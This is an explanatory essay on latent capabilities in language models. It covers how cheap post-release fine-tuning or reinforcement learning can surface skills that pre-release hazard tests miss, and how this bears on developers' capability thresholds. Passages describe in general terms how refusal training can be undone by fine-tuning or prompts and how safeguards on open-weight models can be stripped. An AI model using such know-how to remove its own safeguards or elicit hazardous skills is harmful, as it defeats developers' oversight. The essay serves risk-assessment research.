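# Latent capabilities in language models and the limits of pre-release risk assessment

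## How models are trained, released and tested for hazards

A latent capability is a skill that a language model does not show under ordinary prompting but does show after a small intervention that does not itself teach the skill, such as a short round of extra training. Developers test models for dangerous skills before release and rely partly on the results to decide whether and in what form to release them. If someone can bring out a hidden skill afterwards with little effort, the results understate the danger. Whether that happens depends on how developers train the model, who can access the finished model, and what the tests measure.

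### Training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that developers adjust during training.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and after each batch changes the weights slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Formally, pretraining lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The model learns a good deal of chemistry and programming without anyone designing lessons in them, because they help it predict text about chemistry and text that consists of programs.

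Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. This makes it awkward to test, because it may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions instead of an answer. Pretraining has traditionally accounted for most of the cost of developing a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

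Post-training covers all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers, as in pretraining but on far less text. This teaches a base model to respond to a question by answering it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the better ones. The reward may reflect human preferences. For mathematics and programming, the developer can instead use a program to check the answers, either by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

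Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and the checking program accepts three. The training step then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in those three attempts more likely and those in the other 13 less likely. The developer supplies no worked solution, so the only outside information is whether each attempt was accepted. If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward, and in the simplest version of the method the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

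During post-training, developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A model can therefore score poorly on a hazard test because it refuses to answer, even if it has the knowledge.

Developers can fine-tune a model or train it with RL without changing all its weights. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the trainer learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and runs the model with W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory because the trainer needs to store gradients and running averages only for the small matrices. The full network still has to run during training, so a very large model will not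 fit on modest hardware, however small the add-on.

### Release

Most of the best-known companies keep a finished model's weights on their own servers and let customers send text to the model through an app or a programming interface. This is one of two broad ways to give the public access to a model. It lets the company filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through the programming interface. The customer supplies training examples, and the company trains the model without handing over the weights.

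An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, train it further and share the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists benefits including independent research, adaptation to minority languages and the ability to keep sensitive data on the user's own premises. But the developer permanently gives up control of the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but a motivated person can find another copy. The developer also cannot make users install a fix.

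*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, adds that a release reaches every kind of user at once. A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with no skill in training models can then download.

The distinction between open and closed release is not absolute. Tse and colleagues note that hosted fine-tuning can override a closed model's refusals, and anyone who stole closed weights would have the same access as someone who downloaded open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. It also estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so the question of what others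 can do with released weights now applies to models close to the most capable.

### Hazard tests

Most testing for severe hazards checks whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods.

Automated assessments give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results by machine. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, including interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work. Cybench consists of computer security tasks. Such tests are easy to repeat and cover many topics, but they are a poor substitute for observing a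 person who works with a model for weeks, corrects its mistakes and tries again. They also stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. A biologist might ask the model to plan an experiment, rank several ideas or troubleshoot a procedure, adapting each request to the previous reply. This flexibility lets experts find problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. It also makes the results depend on who the experts are, how long they have, which tools they give the model and how much access the developer allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no problems does not show that the risk is low.

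Human uplift trials measure what a model adds to a person's abilities. Researchers give one group access to the model, leave a control group with ordinary resources such as internet search, and compare their performance. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices access to several leading models for a set of biosecurity knowledge tasks. These novices were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. Uplift is closer to the real concern than the score of a model tested alone, though knowledge tasks are still quite different from laboratory work. The result also depends on the choice of participants, the time allowed and the tasks.

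All three methods test a particular version of a model under particular conditions. The score depends on the model's weights and on the prompts, tools, number of attempts and any extra training the testers used.

### Capability thresholds

Developers use test results to make decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill that call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original logic as a conditional promise to introduce stricter safeguards if a model could, for example, help create dangerous weapons. Zhang counted twelve developers that had published broadly similar policies by April 2026.

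OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on the protections. An internal advisory group reviews both reports and recommends whether to deploy the model, and the company's leaders decide.

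A few developers tie their risk thresholds to benchmark scores, but most describe them in words, such as meaningful assistance to a novice, so someone has to judge whether a set of test results meets them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from additional evaluations that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that the model, suitably equipped, could find previously unreported security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

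A model that crosses a hazard threshold may still be released. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters and monitoring. An open-weight developer has to rely on whatever protection remains in the weights, so if a pre-release test underestimates the hazard, the mistake is harder to correct.

The thresholds also change. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

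### The argument from latent capability

A test result above a threshold shows that the model can do the dangerous thing, because the testers got it to do so, but a result below the threshold is harder to interpret. In remarks that Zhang quotes, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The argument from latent capability, which has four premises, gives one specific reason for this.

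1. The skill is already in the model's weights before reinforcement learning starts.
2. Surfacing the skill costs little next to the cost of pretraining.
3. Someone can pay that cost after release.
4. The evaluator did not surface the skill as fully before release as that person can afterwards.

If all four hold, the pre-release score is not an upper bound on the hazard.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new open-weight model on questions about a hazardous laboratory procedure. The model gets 10% right. The developer has set 30% as the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it publishes the weights. A small team downloads them, rents one machine with eight graphics chips and trains an add-on for a week, using rewards from an automatic checker. The model now gets 45% right. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 1,344 chip-hours of training cost about $4,000, or 0.002% of a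 $200 million pretraining bill.

Before release, the model scored 20 percentage points below the threshold. The developer needed to know whether the highest score the team could reach with the same weights and its own budget would also be below the threshold. The pre-release score supported that conclusion only if the team could raise it by less than 20 points, but it turned out that the team could raise it by 35.

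Real gaps can be larger or smaller than 35 points, or absent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares pretrained models with the performance that post-training can reach and finds that the difference depends on the task. An evaluator therefore cannot get an upper bound by adding 35 points to every score. A score of 45% also does not amount to a catastrophe. Success on written questions may be far from success in a laboratory, and if other freely available models already score 45%, this release has added little risk.

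Each premise can also fail while the other three hold.

The model may never have learned the skill, since developers can filter hazardous material out of the pretraining text. Tse and colleagues point out that a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. In that case, a week of rewards would have nothing to strengthen. The team might still reach 45% by training the model on textbooks and laboratory protocols. The developer's score would again not be an upper bound, but this time because the team had taught the model something new. Access to the material and the cost of training would limit who else could do the same.

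The skill may be present but take a lot of work to bring out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which held that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and that further fine-tuning on a few examples can revive a hidden one. This suggests that little work is needed, though not necessarily for every skill. A long RL run on difficult, slow-to-check tasks could take much longer than the week in the example.

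The cost may also be low for a large company but unaffordable for anyone outside it. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Outsiders cannot fine-tune a closed model at all if its weights stay secure and its owner does not sell fine-tuning. The developer still can, and often does when it updates a model it has already tested.

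Finally, the evaluator may have done the training in advance. If the developer in the example had spent the same week training its own model on the same kind of task, it would have seen a result close to 45% before it published anything. Tse and colleagues recommend this sort of test for open weights because, they argue, ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour. The test's value depends on whether the developer's effort matches that of the most capable person who will later have the weights.

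## What it means for a model to have a capability it does not show

The argument from latent capability starts from the premise that a skill is already in a model's weights before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers cannot identify a model's skills by inspecting its weights, so they must infer them from behaviour, and that inference depends on what it means to have a skill. As Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2025), anyone who treats a test score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

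### Three definitions of capability

Under the narrowest definition, a model has a capability only if it succeeds with ordinary prompting. This definition suits customers who will use the model as supplied, but it excludes latent capabilities, and rewording the questions can change the result even when the weights stay the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

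Under a more generous definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds in at least one of many attempts. Under another, it has the capability if it succeeds after training within a stated budget. The hypothetical open-weight model in the previous section scored 10% with ordinary prompting and 45% after a $4,000 training run. The budget definition is closest to what a developer needs to know before release, because it describes the model's accessible capability, which is the highest performance that a stated actor with a stated budget can get from the weights. But with a large enough budget, a team could teach a model almost anything, so success after training does not by itself show that the model already had the skill.

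Cognitive scientists have long faced a similar problem with people. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks one language in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. An observer would learn little about her other language until she had a reason to use it. Observers can also credit someone with competence they lack, because success may occur without any underlying competence, as *Just aware enough* (2026) points out.

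In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do X if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries". Trying, in their sense, does not require intentions. A model tries to add if addition explains its output better than any alternative does, and an evaluator can test this by changing the input. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model would also answer 57 for 24 + 34, so its success is not evidence that it can add.

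This definition allows for latent capability, because a model can succeed reliably under one set of conditions and fail under many others. It is less helpful with fine-tuning, because Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, on the grounds that fine-tuning differs only in degree from the original training. A skill in the new model is therefore indirect evidence about the old one, and the evidence is stronger when the fine-tuning took very little compute. It is still unclear how little is enough, and researchers have since tried to measure the difference in bits of information or numbers of trained parameters.

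Park and colleagues found that small image generators had a skill before ordinary prompting could elicit it. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. For part of the training, the models drew the wrong thing when prompted but the right thing when the researchers altered their internal representations directly. Making this kind of change requires access to the weights, which a customer who types prompts does not have. These were toy models with a handful of concepts, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that large models behave in the same way.

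### Three causes of a low score

Suppose three models each answer two of 100 hazard questions correctly. Model A refuses 98 questions and gets the other two right. Model B attempts all 100 and has a 2% chance of getting each one right. Model C always gets the same two questions right and the rest wrong. The evaluator records a score of 2% for each model, but they could pose very different risks after release.

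Model A's score mostly reflects what the model is inclined to do, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a propensity and measures separately from capability. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mainly makes a model try to do harmful things less often, while leaving it able to do most of the same things when it tries. Further fine-tuning can undo the change, and a cleverly worded prompt can get around it. Testers who want to know what Model A can do need a version that does not refuse. Its two correct answers are weak evidence of how it would do on the other 98 questions.

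Model B has the skill but does not use it reliably. RL works well for such a model because, if each attempt at a question has a 2% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success 28% of the time.

Model C lacks something that the other 98 questions require, so a team would have to supply the missing knowledge or method.

A developer can tell Models B and C apart by sampling many answers to each question. After 256 attempts per question, Model B would probably have solved about 99 of the 100 and Model C still only two. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar distinction using the probability of success on each task. It treats a task as effectively impossible if the probability is close to zero and as a stable capability if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Tasks between these levels are in an unstable region, where a success may be a lucky guess.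 Most real models will face questions of all these kinds, as well as some that they refuse to answer.

### Repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on a single attempt with probability 0.002 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts.

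Researchers do not know p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k of those attempts that include at least one correct one. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, one correct answer in ten attempts gives an estimated pass@5 of 50%.

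The 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 500 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer. Picking one of the 500 at random gives only a 0.2% chance of getting a correct one. A programmer can run every candidate program against a set of tests and discard the failures, but if an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging all 500 takes 83 hours. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones will on average accept one correct answer and 25 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 4% chance of being right.

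Reinforcement learning can shift the work of picking out good attempts from the user to the trainer. The trainer needs a way to check answers, but the trained model succeeds more often on its first attempt at similar problems, so its users may not need one. A skill that appears once in 500 attempts can therefore matter even to users who could not have recognized the good attempt themselves.

### What reinforcement learning adds

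Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RL with verifiable rewards gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion. For programming and visual problems, they mostly started from models that already followed instructions. They gave the base models no worked examples and typically sampled 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem.

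The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| RL training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
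|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model's chance of success varied greatly between problems. With a 10.2% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 256 attempts at each. On the 31% it never solved, its chance was probably far lower, and may have been zero.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20 and its base model solved 23, including 19 of the same 20. For only two problems, the researchers also measured how probable the RL-trained model's solutions were according to the base model, and found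 that they resembled solutions the base model was already likely to write.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but do not create fundamentally new reasoning. However, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, a method called distillation, still solved clearly more problems than its base model as the number of attempts grew. They took this as evidence that distillation had given the model new reasoning patterns.

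This is good evidence about the RL runs that Yue and colleagues studied, but weaker evidence for a general rule. In their comparison of six RL algorithms, three produced models that scored 69.2% or 69.7% on the competition problems with 256 attempts per problem, level with or slightly above the base model. They also left open whether much more RL would eventually make a model outperform its base model.

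In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues published a challenge, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They wanted to reach the problems that models learn nothing from in ordinary RL because every attempt fails. For each model, they repeated three steps three times. First, they sampled up to 256 attempts per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. Second, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to a few of these problems, using 60 to 103 solutions per model over the three rounds. Third, they ran ordinary RL on problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

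Cai and colleagues tested five models: two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, a Llama 3.1 model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. On MATH500, the Llama model's share rose from 73.6% to 88.0%, but fell to 55.4% with ordinary RL.

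Some of these gains may be less impressive than they look. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten points is three problems. Some starting scores are also below what random guessing would produce. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, but on AIME 2025 Qwen3-8B scored 12.2% and the DeepSeek model 10.0%. These models were presumably repeating the same wrong answers or failing to give a usable one, and fixing that may account for part of the improvement. Ordinary RL without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B to 36.7% on the same test, higher than the 33.3% it reached with the curriculum. The reported figures are also inconsistent in places. For one Qwen2.5 model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but a separate count gives 86.

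It is unclear whether the teacher's solutions elicited a skill or taught one. About 100 worked solutions cannot contain all the mathematics needed for hundreds of different test problems. The teacher was told to give a clear chain of deductions, include a check halfway through and look at an alternative method, so the student may mainly have learned better habits for using mathematics it already knew. That would be close to elicitation. But many of the solutions covered problems that the student had failed in all 256 attempts, and it may have learned new methods from them. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions without RL, or the same curriculum without the solutions, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

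Who could obtain the solutions may matter more for the risk argument. Anyone with access to a better model can get 100 solutions to competition problems, but a better model may refuse to write solutions for a weapons procedure, and few people could write them unaided.

### Hard cases

Guessable answers can make pass@k misleading. With 1,024 attempts, random guessing would solve about 64% of AIME problems, not far below the 77% that the base Qwen2.5-7B solved in the study by Yue and colleagues. To address this, they removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without working, which left 18 of the 30, and then read the solutions to the hardest ones. The base model had reached the correct answer on seven of these. The researchers could judge six of the seven clearly, and they found at least one valid solution for five.

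Even a valid method can reach the right answer by luck. In one solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then writes 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel to give the right final answer. Programming gives stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident. Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern there.

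A skill that appears once in a million attempts is harder to classify. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, a million attempts cost $1,000, so someone with an automatic checker could probably find a success. Someone who needed ten minutes to judge each answer would take more than 80 working years to get through a million. It would also be hard to train the skill with ordinary RL, because only about one group of 16 attempts in 62,500 would contain a success.

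If a model succeeds rarely enough, it stops making sense to say that it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that chooses every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would write a correct solution to any problem, but nobody would say that it could solve the problem. They accept that the required success rate should depend on the skill, since an evaluator may worry about a harmful output even if it is rare. For judging misuse, a reasonable cut-off is the number of attempts that a real attacker could generate and check.

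Sampling cannot show that the chance of success is zero. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. A model with a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time. Some of the problems they classed as out of reach may therefore have been solvable.

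Skills made up of several parts are the hardest to classify as simply present or absent. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task in 0.6% of attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task in 60% of attempts. An evaluator who tested only the whole task would think the model had gained a new skill, although it could already do every part.

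With 30 such steps, the model would at first succeed about once in 4.5 million attempts, and the same improvement in each step would raise its success rate to 21%. No realistic amount of sampling before RL would have found the skill. Real steps are not independent, and a model may correct its mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest one way RL could enable a model to solve problems that repeated sampling from its base model would not solve, without adding new knowledge. Cai and colleagues cite other work reporting that longer, carefully controlled RL does expand what models can solve.

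### From mathematics to hazardous tasks

Competition mathematics and short programming problems are good places to find latent capability, because the pretraining text covers the necessary methods many times and a computer can check the result. Hazardous tasks often lack one or both of these advantages.

Cyberattacks are probably the closest match. A program can often check whether an attack on a test system worked, which makes repeated sampling and RL practical. The knowledge required is also close to ordinary programming, although some attacks depend on details of a particular system that the model may never have seen.

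Models are much further from being able to do laboratory work. If a procedure depends on a detail that was missing from the pretraining text, the model can only guess it, and checking each guess may take weeks in a laboratory. A team could instead train the model on written questions, as in the hypothetical case, but the improvement might not carry over to practical work.

Many hazard tests are also multiple-choice, which makes rare successes hard to identify. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within ten attempts 94% of the time, so pass@k reveals almost nothing about a model's ability on a benchmark such as LAB-Bench. An evaluator looking for rare successes in biology would need open-ended questions and experts to grade the answers. The findings of Yue and colleagues therefore support the first premise fairly directly in mathematics and programming,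 somewhat in cybersecurity, and only slightly in laboratory biology.

If RL does create new skills, the developer loses one way to estimate a ceiling on what RL could achieve. On the view Yue and colleagues defend, a developer with a reliable checker could sample the base model many times before release and treat the result as a rough ceiling. The ceiling would be loose, since it was 69.1% on their competition problems and RL reached only 28.3%.

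If the first premise is false, there is less reason to expect the increase to be easy. RL can readily strengthen a solution that already appears once in 500 attempts, but one that never appears may require much longer training, a stronger teacher or specialist material. If someone can obtain these after release, the pre-release score is still not an upper bound.

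## Surfacing a skill and teaching a new one

A model with a latent skill and a model that lacks it can get the same score on a zero-shot test, where models get no worked examples or further training. The difference appears in training, because a latent skill may need only a few examples to surface, while teaching a missing one takes data that someone must find, buy or write.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference between latent and missing capabilities matters for safety because people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while the barrier to a missing one is higher and more predictable. Accuracy after fine-tuning does not show a developer which kind a model had, since training can bring a model with the latent capability and a model without it to the same score. The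 researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, and Anthropic, therefore propose measuring how much information the model absorbs during training.

### Counting information in bits

Information theory links prediction to the length of messages. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, a code based on the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. An answer with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 takes 0 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this code length is the same as the loss that developers already record during training.

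Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, known as labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. They both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical and the next answer usually takes fewer bits to send. By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

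The length of Alice's whole message is the minimum description length, or MDL:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i just before the model trains on it. The timing is important because a model may have memorised an answer by the second time it sees it.

Even the finished model will not predict new answers perfectly. If its average loss on fresh questions from the same source is L, it would still need n × L bits to encode n new answers. Excess description length (EDL) leaves those bits out:

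EDL = MDL − n × L.

The remainder is the information in the training answers that the model absorbed and can use on questions it has not seen.

In an invented example, two models both start at a loss of 2.0 bits per answer, the loss from guessing at random among four options, and end at 0.3 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 81% on the right option. One has the skill in latent form, and its losses on four training answers are 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 3.0. The finished model's loss on four new answers would be 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 bits, so the EDL is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 bits.

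The other model lacks the skill, and its loss falls in a straight line from 2.0 to 0.3 bits per example over 1,000 examples. The average loss is 1.15 bits, so the MDL is 1,150 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.3 = 300 bits leaves an EDL of about 850 bits, roughly 470 times as much as the latent skill required. Training the model with the latent skill on 1,000 examples too would not narrow the difference, because each extra example adds 0.3 bits to both the MDL and the amount subtracted from it.

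An evaluator who repeats the calculation with training sets of different sizes will also see different patterns:

| Training examples | Latent skill: total EDL | Latent skill: EDL per example | Missing skill: total EDL | Missing skill: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.018 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.0018 | 850 | 0.85 |
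| 2,000 | 1.8 | 0.0009 | 850 | 0.43 |

EDL per example falls from the start when the skill is latent. When the skill is missing, EDL per example can rise while the model is learning, then fall once further examples become redundant. Donoway and colleagues treat the first pattern as a sign of elicitation and the second as a sign of teaching.

To identify elicitation, the evaluator has to compare the information a model absorbed with the improvement it produced, because a small amount of information can also mean that the model has learned very little. After 100 examples, the model that lacks the skill has absorbed only 9 bits, but its loss is still 1.83 bits per answer.

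### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL measures. In one, the answers are random and unrelated to the questions. A model can memorise 1,000 of these answers if it sees them often enough, and its training loss will approach zero. But each four-option answer took about 2 bits to encode when the model first saw it, and each new answer will still take at least 2 bits after training. If that figure stays at 2 bits, the EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. If memorisation makes the model worse on new questions, the EDL can be negative.

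Format is harder to handle. Suppose the training answers read "The answer is B" instead of "B", and the extra wording adds 20 bits to the EDL in the first example, 5 in the second and none after that. The total for the latent skill rises from 1.8 to 26.8 bits, nearly all of it from the wording. For the missing skill, the same 25 bits are concentrated in the first two examples, so EDL per example falls at first, as it would in elicitation, and then rises. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format before measuring.

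One example can be enough to surface a skill. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". An example with the answer "4" shows it which kind of reply the trainer wants. The model learns no arithmetic from this, but its answers to every later arithmetic question can improve.

A skill that consists of many separate facts takes longer to learn. Donoway and colleagues compare learning one to collecting coupons. Each training example shows one fact at random, and the model can answer a question only if it has seen the relevant fact. With 100 facts, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. EDL per example rises until about 179 examples, when the model has seen roughly 83% of the facts, and then declines as repeats become more common. These figures are only illustrations, because real networks do not learn facts so separately,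 and learning one fact may help with another.

### Changing what the model already knows

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to language models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. To reach comparable performance, elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

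Comparing different tasks cannot show that prior knowledge caused this, because a task that takes more bits may just be harder. A better experiment keeps the task the same and varies the model's prior knowledge.

Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in a preview of their empirical results. They first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information the models needed for the target task. The earlier teaching reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the toy model predicts. They used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and the smaller-scale TinyStories-1B.

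*Bits That Count* also reports controlled experiments that link the patterns causally to prior knowledge. The two accounts are similar enough that they probably describe the same research, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

This is the strongest evidence that EDL tracks prior knowledge and not just difficulty. But the experimenters knew what they had taught the models beforehand. An evaluator testing an ordinary model has no such record and must infer the model's prior knowledge from the pattern. Many real skills will also be only partly present, which could produce a mixed pattern.

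### How small an update can be

Researchers can also limit the number of parameters they train to estimate how much a model needs to learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

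If a pretrained model scored 20% and full fine-tuning raised it to 80%, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 50%, and recovering 95% would mean 77%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship across several kinds of task and model, including reasoning models. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same with fewer. The percentages also depend on how well full fine-tuning worked.

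Donoway and colleagues combine the two approaches by dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters. Small add-ons such as LoRA began to do worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when eliciting a skill, and above about 1 bit per parameter when teaching one. They have no theory that predicts these values.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went even lower using RL. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters that already follows instructions, and trained it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

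W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the main directions of the original matrix, and the Ps are random matrices. All of these stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many layers can share them. Thirteen trained numbers can therefore alter nearly every weight in the adapted matrices, but only in a few predetermined ways.

The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the score to 91% by training 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

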